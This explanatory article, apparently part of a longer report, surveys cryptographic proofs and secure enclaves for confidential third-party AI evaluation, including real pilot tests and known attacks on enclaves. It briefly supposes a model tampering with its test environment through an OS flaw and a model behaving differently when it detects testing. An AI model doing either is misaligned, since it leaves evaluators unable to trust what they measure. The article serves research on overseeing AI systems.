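A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lab A could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint, without showing anyone the weights.

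Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose A tells B that multiplying two large tables of numbers, X and Y, gives Z. If each table has n rows and n columns, repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes about n³ steps. B can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and check whether

X(Yr) = Zr,

which takes only about n² steps. If Z is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. In a zero-knowledge proof, A answers random checks of this general kind in a disguised form, so B can trust the result without seeing the tables.

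In safety testing, A has to run the model on B's questions to produce the proof, so A sees the questions. A zero-knowledge proof therefore solves only half of the dual confidentiality problem. It is more useful for showing that A tested the model it promised to test.

Proofs now take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. Proofs made with the paper's own method take about 12 milliseconds to check, but they contain some of the model's weights and activations, so they don't keep the model fully secret.

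*Sable* (2026) compares how long several systems take to prove a model's answer, per parameter and token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while the newer FlashProve took 0.56, partly thanks to better hardware. At those rates, proving a 1,000-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 50 minutes with zkLLM and just under a minute with FlashProve. *Sable*'s system is about as fast as FlashProve on ordinary models but doesn't yet hide the weights.

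Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token sample took between 16 and 131 seconds, depending on the model's size, and fingerprinting the weights took more than two minutes per billion parameters. Training a frontier model involves trillions of tokens, so for now a lab could at best prove small samples of a training run.

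### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that encrypts what it processes so that the machine's operator can't read it. A and B could send the model and the questions to the same enclave, which would run the test, release the agreed result and delete the rest. According to Anthropic, even the operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and the hardware turns off debugging tools that someone could use to watch or alter the program.

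Enclaves can run large models because the graphics chip (GPU) does the calculations at almost full speed. On Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that multiplying large tables of numbers ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Delays arise when data or instructions pass between the main processor and the GPU. The processor has to encrypt everything and copy it to a shared staging area, where the GPU collects and decrypts it.

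The total slowdown therefore depends on how often the software makes this crossing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 1% on a single, well-configured GPU, and 10–13% for training on eight. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a much wider range. The delay between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to enclaves, about 30% with ordinary software on a busy machine, and more than 100% on a machine with few users. Training slowed by 18–32%. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

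| Method | What it keeps secret | Cost on a large model | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | The weights and the questions, but not the architecture | At least 1,000 times normal | The cryptography and, in the fastest systems, each other's honesty in following the procedure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, but not the questions | Falling quickly, but still much slower than running the model | The cryptography |
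| Secure enclave | The weights and the questions | From under 1% to more than double, depending on the software | The chip maker, the software and whoever has physical access to the machine |

### How each side checks the enclave

Before B sends its questions to an enclave on a distant machine, it needs to know that the enclave is real and is running the right program. Attestation provides evidence of both. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can then use the secret key to sign a statement about its software, and nobody without that key can forge the signature.

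The statement contains a measurement, a short code calculated from the software. If H is a function that turns any file into such a code, the measurement builds up as the machine starts:

m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system), m₃ = H(m₂, application).

Changing a single character in any layer changes m₃, but B can't tell from m₃ alone what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same program, and so the same measurement. B can read the code, build it and calculate what m₃ should be, or ask someone it trusts to do so.

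Before releasing any data, B then checks the manufacturer's signature and the measurement. It also checks that the statement contains a random number B has just sent, which shows that the statement isn't an old one. The statement includes a temporary public key that the enclave created when it started. B encrypts its questions with that key, so only the enclave can read them. A makes the same checks before sending its model, so neither has to take the other's word for the result.

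Attestation helps only if the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses enclaves to process private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of which might have let an attacker get around the privacy protections. One of the main lessons was not to trust data that the measurement leaves out, which might include a settings file that changes what the program does without changing its code.

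### The 2024 trial

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tested an enclave with help from OpenMined, a privacy-software group. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test involved no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

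The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a calculation and approve it together. With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on moving the data, running the test and returning the result. The computing would have taken a larger share of the time with a modern model and a full test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure for the evaluation, under two hours once the model and data were in place.

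In the 2024 trial, the researcher who wrote the test could see GPT-2's architecture. This didn't matter because the architecture was public, but a lab would want to hide the architecture of its own model. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect two organisations' real secrets.

### Google's double-blind tests

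The first tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that had been on the market for about a year.

Trask and colleagues explain why an enclave alone wasn't enough. In the millionaires' problem, both sides can read the short program that compares their fortunes. In a model test, each side also brings its own code, which may contain trade secrets. Google's code for running Gemini reveals how the model works, and an evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator grades answers. If both sides hide their code, neither can be sure the other's code won't copy its data out of the enclave.

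One solution is to let each side black out parts of its code but restrict what those parts can do. Even the most secret program consists of simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal nothing by themselves. The hidden parts may use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network, so an evaluator can approve the code without reading all of it.

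A test following this design would run as follows:

1. The two sides agree to work together, and one of them launches an enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, they exchange imitation versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's material.
4. They upload the real model, questions and code in encrypted form.
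5. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave used a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

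Google never received AVERI's questions or the model's answers in readable form. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with descriptive findings and some small-scale measurements. The published paper describes the method but gives no safety scores, so readers can't tell how well Gemini did.

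Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements of the H100, not from the trial. As in 2024, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. A better chip won't speed up either, though standard contracts and software that both sides have already approved might.

### What AVERI still had to trust

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's questions. The technical paper is more careful, noting that an enclave makes cheating difficult but that the chip maker and the cloud provider could still defeat it by working together. For most customers that danger is remote because neither company would gain much, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model.

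AVERI relied on Google in other ways too. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work, so nobody could inspect all of the code or limit it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact version that ran without Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation.

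So AVERI had stronger protection than a promise, but no proof that Google couldn't have read the questions. Google would have had to get around its own published safeguards, probably with the help of several employees, to obtain questions for a small model it was already selling. The arrangement was reasonable for that test, but a government might want more protection for a classified weapons test.

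Using a different machine would have removed some of this dependence. The 2024 trial ran in the cloud of Microsoft, which had no stake in the test, though it and Nvidia checked the attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that verifies the processor and the GPU separately and adds less than 10% to the GPU time for each request. If A and B used a system like this in a cloud neither owned, each would have less reason to worry about the operator. But A would have to send its weights to another company's machines, which some labs would consider a bigger risk.

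### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken the protections of several generations of enclaves. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes some of the methods. Some attacks exploit the shortcuts processors take to save time, which can expose protected data to other software on the same machine. Another altered a processor's voltage to cause errors that revealed secret keys. Manufacturers can fix many of these faults with updates, so a careful party will reject an enclave that hasn't been updated.

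Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Someone who can open the machine may be able to record the traffic between the processor and its memory, look for patterns in the encrypted data, and in some cases recover keys. A stolen attestation key would be especially damaging, because the thief could sign false statements about what an enclave was running. Locked cages and cameras help guard against a dishonest technician but do little to stop the building's owner.

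An enclave that is secure when it starts could also become insecure later. Gloria Z points out that a measurement taken at launch doesn't necessarily describe what the machine is doing an hour later. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to tamper with its own test environment, the measurement would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But a model that found a flaw in the operating system might change the running program without changing the original measurement. Testers would need extra safeguards against this, particularly with models that are good at hacking.

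### Looking inside the model

In the 2026 tests, the evaluators had only black-box access. Interpretability also needs activations. An enclave could refit Lab B's probe to Lab A's model, run it and report how often the probe detected deception, without showing Lab A the labelled texts or Lab B the activations.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a practical test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain used an enclave to run an interpretability tool from the UK's institute on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs. The enclave made the work 33–38% slower, which is acceptable for most research. Normally, the processor can start a long recorded sequence of operations with a single instruction. But the tool needs to stop and copy activations along the way, so the processor has to send each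 instruction separately, and crossing into the enclave delays each one.

The harder problem is deciding what the researcher may take out. Many steps in a neural network have the form

y = Mx,

where x and y are lists of activations and M is a table of weights. If x contains 4,096 numbers, a researcher who sees 4,096 independent pairs of x and y can solve for every weight in M. Each token supplies one pair, so a few thousand words of text might be enough. Letting a partner download raw activations can therefore amount to handing over the model piece by piece.

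*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes "glass-box" access. Evaluators would use a standard interface to study a model inside an enclave, and could obtain useful signals without seeing the raw weights. A separate system would control everything that left the enclave and limit how much an outsider could extract. The paper considers three ways to set this up, which differ in whom the parties have to trust.

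The glass-box proposal describes enclave hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the complete interface. It will be difficult to design well because interpretability researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to see. A researcher limited to a fixed menu of approved measurements can confirm a suspicion but may miss something unexpected, while a more flexible menu gives the lab more to review and puts it at greater risk.

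### Larger models and joint training

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each needs at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, concluded that enclaves were typically not yet practical for large-scale training or for the very largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

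The tests on eight GPUs show that a single large server can already protect some very big models. Trask and colleagues' next milestone is to connect many servers. Every connection needs protection, and the pattern of traffic can reveal something about the model even if the contents are encrypted. According to Verma and Drean, Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs in the same server, but older Hopper chips, such as the H100, don't. A partner who distrusts the machine's owner would therefore want Blackwell chips.

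Joint alignment research would usually require training in the enclave. Suppose B has a secret method that makes models more honest, and A wants to use it. They could put A's model, B's training data and B's code in an enclave, train the model there, and send the new weights to A. The measured slowdowns of 10–32% wouldn't rule this out. But neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 tests involved training, and B's method would be hard to keep secret once A had the new weights. A could compare the old and new weights to see what had changed, and question the new model at length to work out what B had taught it. Without the new weights, though, A would have nothing to sell or release.

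Joint training in an enclave is more promising as an experiment. The enclave could report only that B's method reduced lying on A's model from, say, 8% to 2% without making the model worse at programming. A could then judge what the method was worth before buying it, without seeing the method itself, which would ease the problem that Kenneth Arrow described.

### What the results give away

An enclave can protect everything inside it and still release a result that reveals a secret. Suppose hospital group C tests Lab A's model on 500 patients' records and reports 20 errors. If C later removes one patient's record and reports 19 errors on the other 499, anyone who knows whose record was removed can tell, by comparing the two totals, that the model got that patient's case wrong.

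One defence is to limit how much information leaves the enclave. A total score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it contains at most about 10 bits of information. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, contain about 1.1 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through scores like these. But the limit doesn't protect small secrets. One bit can reveal whether a competitor's model can do something its owner hasn't disclosed, or whether it failed a test for biological weapons.

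Narrow results also make research less useful. A lab that learns only that its model scored 72% for honesty doesn't know which answers were wrong or how to fix them. In Google's tests, AVERI could read every answer, which helped with grading but also revealed a good deal about the model.

Some projects have a person review the results before they are released. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, let an outside evaluator search a private set of training data for three biological agents without seeing the documents. The search flagged about 60 of more than 200,000 documents. EleutherAI inspected the findings and released only a summary. The review protected the data, but a dishonest owner could use one to hide embarrassing results.

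The evaluator in that project also had trouble telling how well the search worked. For influenza, only 21% of the documents the search flagged were relevant, and it missed 43% of the relevant ones. The organisers could measure this because they knew which documents contained the biological agents. An outsider searching a lab's real training data would need to test the search elsewhere first.

### American chips and Chinese partners

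Enclaves are hardest to rely on when the parties are rival states. The trials and measurements described here used protection built into chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American companies. A Chinese institute that sent classified questions to an enclave on one of these chips would have to trust that the US government had not persuaded or forced the manufacturer to help read them.

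The manufacturer's keys are a particular weakness. Gloria Z says that anyone who can issue a manufacturer's certificates could in principle produce a valid attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and considers it probably unacceptable for rivals to depend only on chip makers from one country. Inspecting a chip's design wouldn't fully solve this, because the factory could make something different. Open designs such as OpenTitan are making some security components easier to examine, but outsiders still can't see most of the manufacturing process.

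Using a Chinese chip instead would reverse the problem. Running the test on one chip from each country would help catch false results, since the two answers should agree, but it would give both manufacturers a chance to steal the secrets. The institutes could combine the chips with multi-party computation, so that each chip held only one random-looking part of every secret and a thief would have to break both. This would be very slow with a large model, but it might be practical for a small one or for comparing two short lists.

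The machine's location also matters. American agencies can attempt physical attacks on it if it is in an American data centre, as can Chinese agencies if it is in China. The two sides could put it in a third country, in a sealed room that both guard. They would then mostly be trusting the guards and seals, much as in nuclear inspections.

Enclaves are even less able to show that a state isn't doing something elsewhere. An attestation describes one enclave, and the same computer can run a second one that nobody has declared. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If its owner secretly diverted 1% of this capacity, it could complete 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in

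10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from a data centre under a rival state's control are unlikely to be enough by themselves. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as sensor readings of power use. These measurements are less precise, which is partly an advantage because they reveal fewer secrets.

### What hardware can't make a party do

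Attestation can show that a test ran on a file with a certain fingerprint, but not that this file is the model the lab sells. The lab could submit an unusually cautious version for testing. EleutherAI ran into a similar difficulty with its training data, and left for future work how an evaluator could confirm that the owner had searched the data it promised to search.

A could make this kind of cheating harder by also using enclaves to serve its customers. Anyone could then check that the model answering their questions had the same fingerprint as the tested one. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell enclaves but that their main services for using AI models, including Gemini, don't offer this check. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such a check as feasible with current methods and says Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a particular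 set of weights.

A more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would build such guarantees into the chips that train and run models. A lab could then prove that it had run agreed tests at regular intervals during training. This would make it harder for the lab to prepare a special version of the model for the test. But the lab would have to install the new hardware, and the evaluator would have to trust whoever made it.

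Even the right model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and hardware can't prevent that. Hardware also can't ensure that secret questions are good, though both sides could let an independent expert review them.

The parties can at least use an enclave to stop one of them from hiding a result. Before the test, they could agree that the enclave will send the score to both labs and a government institute at the same time. The party that launched the enclave could still switch it off before it sends the score, but the others would notice.

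The enclave can't make anyone respond to the score. Google received AVERI's report in confidence, and outsiders don't know whether it led to any changes in Gemini. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The law will make labs let auditors in, and an enclave could help those auditors work without exposing the labs' secrets.
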